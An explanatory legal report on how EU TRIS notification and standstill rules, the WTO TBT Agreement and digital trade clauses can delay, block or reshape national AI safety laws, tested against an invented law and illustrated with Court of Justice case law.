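# Trade law notification and standstill rules and their effect on national AI safety laws

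## What are notification and standstill rules, and why do they reach AI safety law?

Notification and standstill rules are the parts of trade law that govern how a country makes technical rules. A notification rule requires a government to send a draft to other governments, or to an international body, before adopting it. A standstill rule then bars the government from adopting the draft for a set period, so that other governments have time to read it and object. Governments first wrote these rules for goods, and the European Union later extended its own to online services. They reach AI safety law because a law that requires developers to test a model, publish information about it or hold back its release often counts as a technical rule on a product or an online service.

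The EU's procedure for its member states is known by the name of its database, TRIS (the Technical Regulation Information System). The World Trade Organization (WTO) covers rules on goods in its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). Newer trade agreements often add digital trade clauses, which mostly limit what a rule may contain without requiring a waiting period.

### Why a safety rule can work like a tariff

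A safety requirement can make foreign products more expensive, as a tariff does, even if it never mentions foreign firms. Suppose a country requires an evaluation of every large AI model, and each evaluation costs €2 million. A local developer that earns €100 million in that country would spend 2 per cent of its revenue there on the test, while a foreign developer that earns €4 million there would spend half and would probably stay out of the market. The foreign developer may also have paid for a similar test at home, and a third country may require another. It is at a further disadvantage if only local companies may do the testing or if the paperwork has to be in the local language.

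The WTO's introductory page *Technical barriers to trade* describes differing national rules as a burden on producers and exporters, and arbitrary ones as a possible excuse for protectionism. It also affirms that members may pursue aims such as health, safety and the environment. Governments can cut a tariff to zero and lose little except revenue, but they cannot simply abolish the rules that stop boilers from exploding, so trade law allows such rules subject to conditions. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a technical regulation (a mandatory rule on a product's characteristics) must treat imports no less favourably than domestic goods and restrict trade no more than a legitimate objective requires. The agreement's open-ended list of legitimate objectives includes national security and human health or safety, the usual grounds for AI safety laws.

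Notification is a procedural duty that applies to draft laws, because changing a draft is much easier than repealing a law. By the time a law is in force, firms have spent money on complying, and an objector may have no remedy short of a formal dispute. WTO members must therefore notify at a stage "when amendments can still be introduced and comments taken into account". The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015), the legal basis of TRIS, similarly defines a draft as a text to which a government can still make substantial amendments.

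The EU procedure grew out of the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur merely because it contained less alcohol than German law required. Goods lawfully on sale in one member state should, as a rule, be free to move to the others. According to a European Commission guide to the procedure, the Commission, the EU's executive, based a new single-market policy on that ruling at the start of the 1980s. A notification directive followed in the same decade. In 1998 the EU extended it to information society services, meaning services normally provided for pay, at a distance, electronically and at the user's individual request.

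That extension brings AI into the EU procedure. A chatbot subscription, or paid access to a model through a programming interface, meets every part of the definition because the customer pays, is in a different place from the provider, connects over the internet and requests the service. But the directive covers a rule on services only if at least some of its provisions regulate such services in an explicit and targeted way. So it usually covers a law written for AI models offered online, but not a general consumer law that happens to apply to chatbots. A technical regulation in the EU sense can therefore be a rule on an online service or a ban on one. The WTO definition covers only products, and it is hard to say whether a model accessed over the internet is one.

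The TBT Agreement can also reach AI safety law through its separate notification duty for conformity assessment procedures, which are the tests, inspections and certifications that show whether a product meets a requirement. A mandatory evaluation of an AI model looks much like one of these, provided the model counts as a product. The negotiators of the early 1990s did not have AI in mind, but WTO members have since taken it up. The WTO reported in *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) that in October 2025 the committee overseeing the agreement was preparing a discussion of critical and emerging technologies for November.

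### The three regimes compared

| | TRIS | TBT Agreement | Digital trade clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | EU member states and some neighbouring countries | WTO members, among them the EU itself | The parties to each agreement |
| What governments must notify | Draft technical regulations in the EU sense: rules on products and rules aimed at information society services | Draft technical regulations in the WTO sense, and conformity assessment procedures, if they may significantly affect trade and do not follow an international standard | Usually nothing; the clauses limit content, for example by barring demands for source code |
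| How long the wait is | Three months, longer after a formal objection, and up to 18 months if EU legislation on the subject is under way | A "reasonable time" for comments, with no fixed standstill | None |
| What follows a breach | National courts can refuse to apply the rule to individuals and firms | Another member can complain in the TBT Committee or bring a WTO dispute | Another party can bring a dispute under the agreement |

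TRIS extends beyond the EU to the countries of the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association, Northern Ireland and Türkiye, according to a 2023 European Commission leaflet. It places no duty on the EU's own institutions, so the EU did not have to notify its AI Act through it. For its own product rules, the EU instead has notification duties to the other WTO members under the TBT Agreement. That agreement also requires each member to ensure that the technical regulations of governments directly below the central one, such as American states, are notified, unless their content is substantially the same as that of a national rule already notified.

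In practice, EU and WTO rules differ most in what happens after a breach. As the European Commission explains in *The notification procedure in brief*, the Court of Justice has held that national courts can declare a rule inapplicable to individuals if the government never notified it (the *CIA Security* judgment of 1996) or adopted it during the standstill (*Unilever*, 2000). A company facing a fine under a national AI law could therefore raise the missing notification as a defence. Under WTO law, the company would have to persuade its own government to complain, and governments have many reasons not to.

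Unlike the other two regimes, digital trade clauses apply to a rule's substance, and its adoption date hardly matters. The digital trade title of the *EU–United Kingdom Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2020) covers the usual range of topics, with articles on source code, cross-border data flows, prior authorisation, the right to regulate and exceptions. Elsewhere, the agreement has articles on early information about planned regulation and on public consultation, which resemble notification. Another article excludes that whole part of the agreement from dispute settlement, so neither side can enforce it against the other.

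### Blocking, delaying and reshaping

Trade law can block a national rule by making it unlawful or unenforceable, delay it, or reshape it by changing its text.

When courts refuse to apply a rule because the government did not notify it, the rule stays in the statute. Some firms may keep obeying it out of caution or ignorance, but the regulator can no longer force them to.

Delay is probably the mildest effect of these rules for boilers, but the harm from waiting is less certain for AI. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which the technology changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious risks. A three-month standstill makes a late rule more likely, but it also gives the government time to hear criticism from other regulators,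 which is useful if the draft is poor.

Reshaping is the hardest effect to observe, because officials who know that a draft must go to Brussels or Geneva can trim it beforehand and leave no public trace. When a government instead publishes its draft and changes a clause after an objection, anyone can compare the two versions. The EU procedure also gives a parliament in a hurry a reason to accept amendments that weaken a bill and to resist those that strengthen it. Under the EU directive, a government that makes a notified draft stricter, or adds requirements to it, must notify and wait again, while softening a requirement does not by itself restart the process.

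### Three kinds of AI safety rule

Evaluation rules require someone to test an AI system against set criteria. In a black-box evaluation, the tester sends inputs and judges the outputs. In a white-box evaluation, the tester also has access to internals such as the code and the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, includes evaluation rules. According to *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a summary by the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia, high-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment before deployment and again after significant changes. A registered or recognised organisation must assess systems on a list that the prime minister is to issue, while providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own. The assessment covers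 areas such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, so it seems closer to an audit of the provider than to a search for dangerous capabilities. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in medicine, education and finance.

Disclosure rules make developers or providers tell users, the public or a regulator something about a system. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires providers of generative and "high-impact" AI to notify users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and in many cases to label what it generates. The government is holding back most fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration, the US government's export-promotion agency, advises American companies in *South Korea AI Basic Act* to treat the law as a question of market entry and to prepare notices in Korean.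 It also notes that companies without an office in Korea may have to appoint a local representative above certain thresholds, such as a million average daily users there, a duty that only foreign firms can incur. This doesn't show that the Korean law is protectionist, but it does show how quickly exporters come to see a transparency rule as a trade matter.

Deployment rules decide whether a model may be released or stay available to the public, and on what terms. The EU's AI Act contains the clearest example now in operation. Its obligations for general-purpose models, the large models that people can use for many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has since had the power to evaluate models,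 restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, wherever they are based, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### An invented law

Real statutes mix these kinds of rule in different proportions, which makes them hard to compare across regimes. The invented law below is short enough to remember and similar enough to real laws to be a fair test.

- (a) A model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations must pass an evaluation by an approved tester before release.
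- (b) Developers must publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit serious risks, and must report serious incidents.
- (c) The regulator may inspect a model's code and weights.
- (d) The regulator may suspend a model.

Clause (a) contains a compute threshold, which limits the rule to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train at that scale, so in most countries the clause would apply almost entirely to foreign models, even though its wording is neutral.

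The threshold has a real counterpart in South Korea, where training compute above 10^26 operations is one of the criteria that can trigger extra risk-management duties. Requirements to use an approved tester are rarer. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the Massachusetts Senate passed one in July 2026. The House version of the bill has no such requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree. Enough other proposals are circulating that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has published an overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

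Clause (b) is the least unusual, since California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. As GovAI describes it, California's law lets companies design their own risk practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and allows public bodies to check their claims.

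Clauses (c) and (d) draw on the Commission's current powers over general-purpose models. Clause (c) is the most likely to conflict with a source code clause, which is a treaty promise not to require access to, or transfer of, the source code of software that the other party's firms own. Vietnam's legislators were more cautious in their rules for medium-risk systems. Rajah & Tann Asia notes that providers there must explain to the authorities how a system works, but need not disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters.

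The report tests the invented law against the three regimes twice, with the same wording, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the regime. In one version, an EU member state adopts it. That state must use TRIS, and it also faces pre-emption, which means that member states cannot make their own rules on a matter that an EU law fully settles. The AI Act already regulates general-purpose models, so pre-emption is a serious obstacle, and correct notification does not remove it. In the other version, a WTO member outside the EU adopts the law. That country does not answer to the Commission or have to observe a standstill. Its constraints are the TBT Agreement if a model is a product, the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) if it is a service, and any digital trade clauses the country has signed.

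## How long can the EU's TRIS procedure hold up a national AI rule?

The procedure usually holds up a national AI rule for three or four months. An EU member state that wants to adopt the invented law must wait three months after notifying it. If the Commission or another government formally objects, the wait grows to four months for a rule on an online service and longer for a rule on a product. The wait can reach 12 or 18 months, but for a rule on an online service this happens only if EU legislation on the same matter is already before the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote on EU laws.

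### What a government has to notify

The European Union's directive applies to draft technical regulations. These include required product characteristics, such as test methods and conformity assessment procedures; general requirements for starting or running an online service; and bans on making, importing, selling or using a product, or on providing or using a service. According to the European Commission's guide to the procedure, *Single Market Transparency Directive*, the Court of Justice counts a measure as a ban on use only if it leaves no reasonable use beyond a marginal one. A partial restriction may still be notifiable as a requirement.

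Governments must notify some non-binding measures. If a law refers to a code of practice, and firms that follow the code are presumed to comply with the law, the government must notify. It must also notify voluntary agreements that a public authority signs and that commit firms to technical specifications or rules on services. A ministry that agreed with several chatbot providers on testing before release would therefore probably have to notify the European Commission, even if no bill was planned. Governments must also notify technical requirements that they promote through taxes or subsidies, but no standstill applies to those.

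A rule's operative text and statement of reasons both count in deciding whether it is "specifically aimed" at information society services, meaning that it regulates them in an explicit and targeted way. If even one paragraph of a long act meets this test, the government must send the full text of the act, but the standstill applies only to the technical regulations in it.

The European Commission's guide cites several judgments on when a rule is specifically aimed at online services. In *Star Taxi App* (2020), the Court held that a taxi dispatching rule was not, because it covered telephone and app services alike and never mentioned the information society. In *VG Media* (2019), it held that the stated reasons for a rule, including the preparatory papers, can show its object even if the wording alone does not. So neutral wording may not keep an AI bill out of the procedure if the explanatory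 memorandum focuses on chatbots.

The payment that makes something an information society service need not come from the user, so a free chatbot funded by advertising qualifies. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if a university gives it away without advertising or paying customers.

### The invented law, clause by clause

Clause (a), the evaluation before release, does not mention online services, so on its wording alone it looks like the taxi rule. But releasing a model above the compute threshold nearly always means offering it through a website or a programming interface. If the draft or its memorandum defines release in that way, the clause explicitly targets online services. The guide lists authorisation and licensing schemes among its examples of rules on online services, but it also cites *Falbert* (2017), in which the Court held that provisions merely requiring prior authorisation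 for a business activity are not technical regulations. Clause (a) goes further than a bare licence because it sets a test and limits who may carry it out, so a careful government would notify it.

If clause (a) also covered models built into cars or robots, it would be a requirement on products as well, and the longer product timetable could apply.

Clause (b), on safety frameworks and incident reports, is easier to classify. The guide lists reporting obligations as an example of a notifiable rule on the supply of online services. Some developers may train a model only for their own use, but the clause is still notifiable if part of its object is to regulate developers that offer online services.

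Clause (c) lets the regulator inspect code and weights. Rules on services include provisions about the service provider, so a duty on providers of online models to open those models to inspectors fits the definition. A long-standing power to inspect the premises and records of any business would not, even if the regulator later used it on an AI company.

The government would have to notify clause (d) because it sets a condition on which a provider may stay in business. Bans on providing a service are also notifiable, but the clause itself bans nothing, even though a suspension under it stops a service. The regulator should not have to notify each order suspending a named model, because a rule on services must be a requirement "of a general nature". Having to wait three months before each suspension would make the power useless in an emergency.

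Governments that are unsure whether they must notify a rule have good reason to do so, since an unnecessary notification delays the rule by a few months, while national courts can refuse to apply a rule that should have been notified. Denmark notified its deepfake bill as a rule on online services, although the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2025) on the bill records that it would affect such services only "indirectly".

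### Measures that carry out EU law

Article 7 exempts measures that a member state adopts to comply with a binding EU act that leads to technical specifications or rules on services. The exemption exists because an EU rule that every member state adopts creates no barrier between them. A government could therefore present its AI law as mere implementation of the AI Act and skip the procedure.

The Court of Justice has read the exemption strictly, requiring a direct link between the EU act and the national measure. The exemption does not apply where the EU act leaves governments discretion. In *Unilever*, Italy defended its olive oil labelling rules by pointing to an EU directive on food labels. The Court found the directive too general for the exemption to apply, because Italy had made the relevant choices itself.

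*Canal Satélite Digital* (2002) is closer to the invented law. Spain had transposed an EU directive on television signals and added a system of prior authorisation that the directive did not contain. The Court held that the exemption from notification covered the transposition but not the addition. By the same reasoning, a national law that names the authority responsible for the AI Act would need no notification for that provision, but an approved-tester requirement that the AI Act does not contain would need notification even if it were in the same law.

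Measures under an international agreement are similarly exempt only if all the member states are parties and the agreement leaves no scope for divergence. If a draft merely transposes the full text of an international or European standard, the government need only tell the Commission which standard it is. That could one day help with model evaluation methods, if a suitable standard exists.

### The standstill periods

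Article 6(1) requires a government to postpone adopting a draft for three months from the date the Commission receives it. According to the guide, the three months do not start until the Commission also has the documents it needs, such as the basic law that the draft amends, so an incomplete file can delay a government further.

The standstill bars only adoption, so a parliament may keep debating the bill while it runs. A government may notify at any point when substantial amendments are still possible. If it notifies at the start of the parliamentary process, the standstill may well expire before the final vote and cause no delay. But notifying early also leaves more time for an amendment that forces the government to notify again.

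A detailed opinion is a formal objection by the Commission or another member state that the draft may create obstacles in the internal market. If one arrives within the first three months, the total wait becomes four months for a rule on services or a voluntary agreement, and six months for a rule on a product. Both periods run from the day the Commission receives the draft. Later or additional objections within the three months do not extend the wait further.

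Only the Commission can impose the longer periods, and it must make the necessary announcement within the first three months.

- Under Article 6(3), the wait is 12 months if the Commission announces that it intends to propose or adopt binding EU legislation on the matter. This provision excludes rules on services.
- Under Article 6(4), the wait is 12 months if the Commission finds that the draft concerns a matter covered by a proposal already before the Parliament and the Council. This provision includes rules on services.
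- Under Article 6(5), either of those periods grows to 18 months if the Council adopts its position at first reading, a formal stage of EU lawmaking, while the period is running.

An EU plan to legislate on chatbots would therefore not hold up a national chatbot law beyond the usual period, even if drafting were well advanced. The Commission would first have to make a formal proposal. The longer standstill periods also lapse if the Commission withdraws its proposal or the EU adopts the act. The AI Act cannot support a postponement because it has already been adopted, but a pending proposal to amend it could if it dealt with the same matter as the national draft. Once an EU act is in place, the national government faces pre-emption, which does not expire.

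According to the guide, the Commission uses the power cautiously because it is uncertain how long the EU's own legislative process will take. In the worst case, a member state could wait 18 months and the EU would still have no law.

### The calendar for a draft notified on 1 February 2027

The Commission ends the three-month standstill period three months and one day after it receives a draft. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2025) on a Belgian draft gives 10 December 2025 as the date of receipt and 11 March 2026 as the end of the period. Its *Mitteilung der Kommission* (2024) on an Italian draft gives 7 October 2024 and 8 January 2025.

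If the Commission receives the invented law on Monday 1 February 2027, three months counted this way end on Sunday 2 May. The EU's general rules on time limits extend a period that ends on a weekend to the next working day, here Monday 3 May. The government could adopt the law from the day after each date in the table.

| What happens | End of standstill for a rule on an online service | End of standstill for a rule on a product |
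|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts, or the Commission and other states send only comments | 3 May 2027 | 3 May 2027 |
| The Commission or another state delivers a detailed opinion | 2 June 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| The Commission announces that it intends to propose EU legislation | 3 May 2027 (no extension) | 2 February 2028 |
| The Commission finds that a pending EU proposal covers the matter | 2 February 2028 | 2 February 2028 |
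| The Council then adopts a first-reading position during the 12 months | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| The Commission accepts that the case is urgent | No standstill | No standstill |

National drafts tend to take longer to adopt than the standstill lasts, for reasons that have little to do with it. According to its log, the European Commission received an Italian draft on online services on 16 October 2024 and issued a detailed opinion on 15 January 2025, two days before the three-month standstill was due to end. The opinion extended the standstill to 17 February. Italy replied a week later, and the Commission acknowledged the adopted text only on 21 October, eight months after Italy had become free to adopt it.

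A Belgian draft followed the six-month timetable. According to the European Commission's log, the Commission received the draft on 9 September 2025 and sent a detailed opinion on 8 December, and Spain sent another the next day. Belgium answered both on 10 March 2026, the last day of the standstill by the Commission's count. The Commission responded to that answer on 22 May, more than ten weeks after the standstill had ended. Nothing in the directive obliges a government to wait for such a response before adopting its draft.

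### Amendments that restart the clock

A government must notify a draft law again and wait out a new standstill if amendments make its requirements stricter, significantly change its scope or shorten its timetable for implementation. Such amendments are probably the most likely way for the procedure to delay an AI law by more than four months, because parliaments often amend AI bills and tend to do so late.

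Suppose the national parliament lowers the compute threshold in clause (a) from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, so that the law covers more models. If the Commission receives the revised draft on 1 June 2027, the new standstill period ends on 2 September. A detailed opinion would extend it to Monday 4 October, eight months after the original notification. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would also alter the law's scope, and the directive's wording does not distinguish between widening and narrowing. But the Commission's summary of the procedure gives only the "extension of the scope" as an example, so narrowing the law probably would not require a new notification.

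Bringing forward the date on which the law takes effect can also require a fresh notification. In *Ivansson* (2014), the Court left it to the national court to decide whether a change to the timetable was significant enough.

Two kinds of change do not restart the standstill. A government may restate rules that already apply, for instance in a consolidated text, and it may make amendments that the Commission has requested to remove a barrier. The second exception makes it easy to accept the Commission's objections. If the Commission objected that clause (a) did not recognise evaluations done elsewhere, the government could add a sentence accepting equivalent ones and adopt the law as soon as the existing standstill ended.

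### Urgent cases

The standstill does not apply if serious and unforeseeable circumstances oblige a government to act immediately to protect public health or safety, animals or plants. For rules on services, public policy, in particular the protection of minors, is also a valid ground. The government must still notify the rule and give its reasons for urgency. If the Commission rejects them, the ordinary standstill period runs from the date of notification, so an unsuccessful request does not lengthen the wait.

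The urgency exception requires serious and unforeseeable circumstances, and the Commission interprets it strictly. Its guide rules out deadlines for transposing a directive, proceedings before the Court of Justice, purely economic grounds and the political agenda before an election. However, a delay of three or four months can do the most damage to an AI bill just before an election, because the parliament may dissolve before it can vote.

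The invented law would probably struggle to qualify as urgent. Its backers could call the risks serious, but governments have discussed dangerous AI models for years, so the general risk would be hard to describe as unforeseeable. An emergency rule would have a better chance if it followed a specific event, such as a new type of AI agent disabling hospital systems. The Commission has also been a little more generous than the wording suggests. It has accepted urgency for measures against websites that incite terrorism, and for rules on cooperation between encrypted messaging services and intelligence bodies while the so-called Islamic State was expanding. Terrorism was already a known risk by then, so a sudden worsening of a known danger may be enough.

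### Why the objection matters more than the extra month

Comments and detailed opinions differ in their legal weight and in their effect on timing. The Commission and other governments send comments when a draft seems lawful but needs clarification, or to warn of obligations under a coming EU act. The notifying government must take comments into account "as far as possible" but has no formal duty to reply.

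A detailed opinion is an allegation that the draft would break EU law if adopted. The government must report how it proposes to respond, for example by withdrawing, amending or defending the disputed provision. For a rule on services, it must also indicate, where appropriate, why it cannot follow the opinion. The Commission then comments on the reply. It cannot veto the law, so the government may adopt the draft unchanged once the standstill ends. If it does, the Commission can start infringement proceedings, which may end before the Court of Justice. Another member state can also bring a case, though this is rare.

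For rules on online services, the opinion adds only one month, a minor nuisance for a ministry that has spent a year or two on a bill. The opinion's content is much more troublesome, because it identifies in writing the provisions the Commission considers unlawful while they are still easy to change. If the opinion appears in the public database, companies' lawyers can later cite it against the law. Italy received one on its AI bill on 5 November 2024, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

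The guide indicates the arguments the Commission would probably raise against the invented law. EU law treats any measure that prohibits, impedes or makes less attractive the provision of services across borders as a restriction. In a field that EU law has not harmonised, a government may justify a restriction if it is suitable, necessary and proportionate to a public objective. A rule on remote services fails that test if it makes no allowance for requirements that the provider already meets in its home member state. Clause (a) makes no such allowance, so a French developer whose model had passed an equivalent evaluation in France would have to pay for another. The Commission has made it a priority to oppose blanket rules of this kind. Clause (b) would be easier to defend, at least if developers could publish the same safety framework everywhere.

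If nobody reacts to a draft within three months, the government may adopt it, but the Commission can still challenge the final law under the treaties or other EU legislation.

### How often governments meet an objection

Most notified drafts receive no detailed opinion. The European Commission's *Notifications in the field of technical regulations (TRIS) and services (IMI)* counts 787 notified drafts between October 2024 and September 2025, of which governments withdrew 29. The Commission issued 40 detailed opinions and 59 comments, and member states sent one another 43 detailed opinions and 70 comments. Even if every detailed opinion had concerned a different draft, about nine drafts in ten would have received none.

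The Commission calls the latest increase in its own reactions, 11 per cent in a year, a source of concern. The increase came entirely from detailed opinions, its formal objections, which rose by about a third. The number of comments, a milder reaction, stayed the same. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)481* (2022) records 3,553 notifications from 2016 to 2020, with 212 detailed opinions and 816 comments from the Commission. It therefore sent detailed opinions on about 6 per cent of drafts in that period and 5 per cent in the latest year, while its comments fell from 23 per cent of drafts to less than 8.

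These averages cover every sector, and agriculture, construction and transport alone supplied almost half of the drafts in the latest year. AI bills may well attract objections more often, because they regulate cross-border services in a field where the EU has its own detailed law. Anyone can also submit a contribution on a notified draft through the database, in any official EU language. In the latest year the Commission received 611 contributions on 94 drafts, a small minority of those notified. An AI law that applies to a few large companies would probably attract contributions too.

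It is harder to find out how often governments change their drafts in response. They must send the Commission the final text after adoption, but it had received final texts for only 240 of the 787 notifications (30 per cent). Some of the remaining drafts were probably still in parliament. Until the other texts arrive, nobody can compare the notified and adopted versions of most drafts.

On 29 April 2026 the European Commission published guidance on proportionality for governments that notify drafts (*Commission aims to tackle ‘Terrible Ten’ Single Market barriers*, 2026). In its guide, the Commission invites member states to make a robust assessment of proportionality, so that it and other governments can discuss the evidence before a new barrier appears. For clause (a), a ministry would have to explain why it chose 10^26 operations, why the tester needs official approval and why an evaluation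 from another member state would not do. Writing that explanation could easily take longer than the month that a detailed opinion adds.

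## What happens to a rule that was never notified?

National courts must refuse to apply a rule that was never notified. The directive behind TRIS contains no penalty for a government that skips the procedure, so the Court of Justice created this one in 1996. In 2000 it extended the penalty to rules that governments adopt during the standstill. Another EU law, the E-Commerce Directive, can make a rule on online services unenforceable against some companies even if the government followed the TRIS procedure correctly.

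### Burglar alarms and olive oil

The penalty dates from the Court of Justice's *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996), a dispute between three companies that sold alarm systems in Belgium. CIA Security sued two competitors in the commercial court in Liège for claiming that its Andromède alarm did not meet Belgian law. The competitors asked the court to stop CIA Security from trading, arguing that it had no licence to run a security firm and was selling an unapproved alarm. A 1991 decree, which Belgium had never notified, required a committee to approve new alarm equipment before sale, after tests of its reliability, its sensitivity to false alarms and its resistance to tampering. Clause (a) of the invented law, which requires an approved tester to evaluate a model before release, has almost the same structure.

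Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued that courts should enforce such rules anyway. They said the directive created duties only between governments and the Commission, and its text did not address the effects of a breach. The Court disagreed. Notification lets the Commission and other governments examine a trade barrier and propose changes before it exists, and the Court reasoned that this control would be more effective if a breach made the rule inapplicable. It contrasted *Enichem* (1989), which concerned a waste directive that only required governments to inform the Commission of their plans. The duty to notify was also precise and unconditional, so under EU law companies could rely on it in their national courts.

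The court in Liège therefore had to disregard the approval decree. The licence requirement still applied, because it set conditions for running a security firm and did not define the characteristics of a product.

In *Unilever Italia*, decided by the Court of Justice in 2000, Italy had notified its law on olive oil labels but adopted it before the standstill ended. The Italian parliament was already debating the bill when the Commission heard of it and asked for a notification, which Italy sent on 4 May 1998. On 23 July the Commission announced that it would make EU rules on the subject, and this extended the standstill to a year. Eleven days later the Italian president signed the law. At the end of September Unilever delivered 648 litres of extra virgin oil, worth 5.3 million lire (about €2,750), to Central Food, which refused to pay because the labels did not follow the new law.

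The Court treated a breach of the standstill the same as a failure to notify, and held that the Milan court had to ignore the labelling law. This was awkward because a directive binds governments and cannot impose obligations on private parties, yet Central Food lost a defence it had relied on under an Italian statute in force. The Court reasoned that the directive did not set any terms for the sale. It only removed the Italian rule, and the rest of the applicable law decided who owed what.

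Both companies were Italian, so a firm can use the defence against its own country's law. The defence could also arise in AI disputes that involve no regulator. Suppose a hospital refuses to pay for access to a model because the developer has no evaluation under clause (a). If the government never notified the clause, the developer can sue for the price, and the court must ignore the clause. A competitor's unfair competition claim based on the missing evaluation should also fail.

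### The limits of the penalty

The European Commission's *Case-law on Directive (EU) 2015/1535* contains extracts from several judgments that limit the penalty for failing to notify. The most important limit is that only the technical regulations in an unnotified law become inapplicable. *Ince* (2016) concerned a treaty on gambling between the German states. The Court counted the bans on offering and advertising gambling online as rules on services, but not the requirement to hold a licence for sports betting. In the invented law, a missing notification would not affect clauses that only named the regulator or set out its budget.

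A law can also be only partly notified if parliament makes it stricter after notification, for example by lowering the training compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 without notifying the change. A developer whose model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train could resist a fine because the draft that other governments saw did not cover the model. It is harder to predict whether a developer at 2 × 10^26 could do the same. The notified draft covered its model, which favours upholding the fine, but the adopted law contains only the lower threshold, which was never notified.

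An act that only empowers a minister to write testing rules is not a technical regulation, because it has no legal effect on companies. If the act itself requires companies to seek approval, it is a technical regulation even before the minister writes any rules. AI laws often leave the details to later decrees, so a government may have to notify both the act and the decrees.

Other rules don't have to be notified because they concern something other than online services. In *Uber France* (2018), the Court considered criminal penalties for organising a system that connects customers with drivers who lack the necessary authorisation. It classed Uber's service as transport, because Uber supplied the app without which the drivers would not have worked and had decisive influence over how they worked. France therefore did not have to notify the penalties as a rule on online services. In *Star Taxi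 App*, the app was an online service, but the taxi rule was exempt because it did not target such services. The reasoning in *Uber France* might also exempt a law on driverless taxis, because the AI is part of a transport service. It would not exempt a law on chatbots, because a chatbot provider sells the model's output itself.

In *Lemmens* (1998), a driver facing a drink-driving charge objected that the government had never notified its rules on breath-testing equipment. The Court allowed the evidence because the police's use of the device did not obstruct trade. If a regulator tested an AI model with software that met an unnotified specification, the developer might likewise be unable to exclude the results from a case under a different, valid law.

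Companies also cannot claim damages under EU law for a breach of the notification or standstill duty, as the Court held in *Berlington Hungary* (2015). A developer that spent €2 million on an evaluation under an unnotified law would have to seek a remedy in national law, if there is one.

Governments have tried several ways to avoid the duty to notify, with little success. The Court has held that the reasons for a rule do not affect whether it is a technical regulation, so a safety purpose does not exempt it. Putting the rule in the criminal code does not exempt it either, nor does a government's own view that it will not affect trade. In *Papier Mettler Italia* (2023), Italy had adopted a decree six days after notifying it, but made its entry into force conditional on the notification procedure ending successfully. The Court rejected this because the decree could already affect trade once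 published, and its early adoption had left no time to consider other governments' objections.

A government can correct a failure to notify by notifying the rule and then adopting it again. After the Commission took formal action over the alarm decree, Belgium notified a nearly identical text in February 1993 and adopted it in March 1994. The main change, which the Commission had suggested, was to the article on tests already done in other member states.

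### The duty to ask the home state first

TRIS covers draft rules, while the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 covers cases where a government applies a rule to an online service from another member state. Under the directive's country-of-origin principle, the state where the provider is established supervises the service, and other member states may not restrict it for reasons that fall within the "coordinated field". That field covers almost any requirement for starting or running an online service, including requirements in general laws.

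Article 3(4) allows exceptions for restrictions that protect public policy, public health, public security or consumers. A restriction must be proportionate and target a "given" service that harms one of these interests or seriously threatens to. Before acting, the government must ask the home state to deal with the problem and tell both that state and the Commission what it intends to do. In urgent cases it may act first and notify them afterwards.

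In *Airbnb Ireland* (2019), the Court extended the TRIS penalty, unenforceability, to the duty to notify under the E-Commerce Directive. A French association of accommodation businesses had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the licence required by France's Hoguet Law of 1970. The Court classed Airbnb as an online service because it neither set the rents nor chose the hosts. France had not notified the Hoguet Law to the Commission under the directive, so it could not apply the law to Airbnb, regardless of whether the licence requirement was justified.

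*Google Ireland* (2023) is a bigger obstacle for an AI law, because the Court of Justice objected to the kind of rule Austria had made. According to the Court's press release, *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), Austria had required domestic and foreign communication platforms to set up mechanisms for reporting and checking potentially illegal content. The Court held that a member state may not impose general and abstract obligations on a platform from another member state. According to the law reporters ICLR, a measure that applies to every provider in a category is not a measure against a "given" service, so Article 3(4) cannot authorise it. Even an aim such as public safety does not justify a general measure, according to *CJEU curtails EU member states regulatory powers over online services*, a note on the case by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

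In June 2026 the Grand Chamber, a larger formation of the Court for important cases, returned to the question in *WebGroup*. France's criminal code forbids making pornography accessible to minors, and its media regulator had sent formal notices requiring age checks to two Czech companies that ran pornographic websites. Despite the title of the Court of Justice's *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites* (2026), the ruling is only a partial retreat from *Google Ireland*. According to the Court of Justice's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), France still cannot apply the general obligation in its criminal code to providers from other member states. The formal notices can qualify for the exception, because each concerned one company and its service. France also had to notify the Commission and ask the Czech authorities to act first, unless the matter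 was urgent, and the French court must check whether it did.

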